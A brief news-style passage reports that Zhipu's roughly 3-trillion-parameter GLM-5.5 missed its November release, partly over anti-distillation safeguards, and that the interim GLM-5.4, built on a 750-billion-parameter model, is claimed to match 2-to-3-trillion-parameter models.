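GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI), has roughly 3 trillion parameters and missed its planned November release, partly because of safeguards against distillation. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true across a wide range of tasks, the design and the training that came with it have the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by about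 2.7 to 4.
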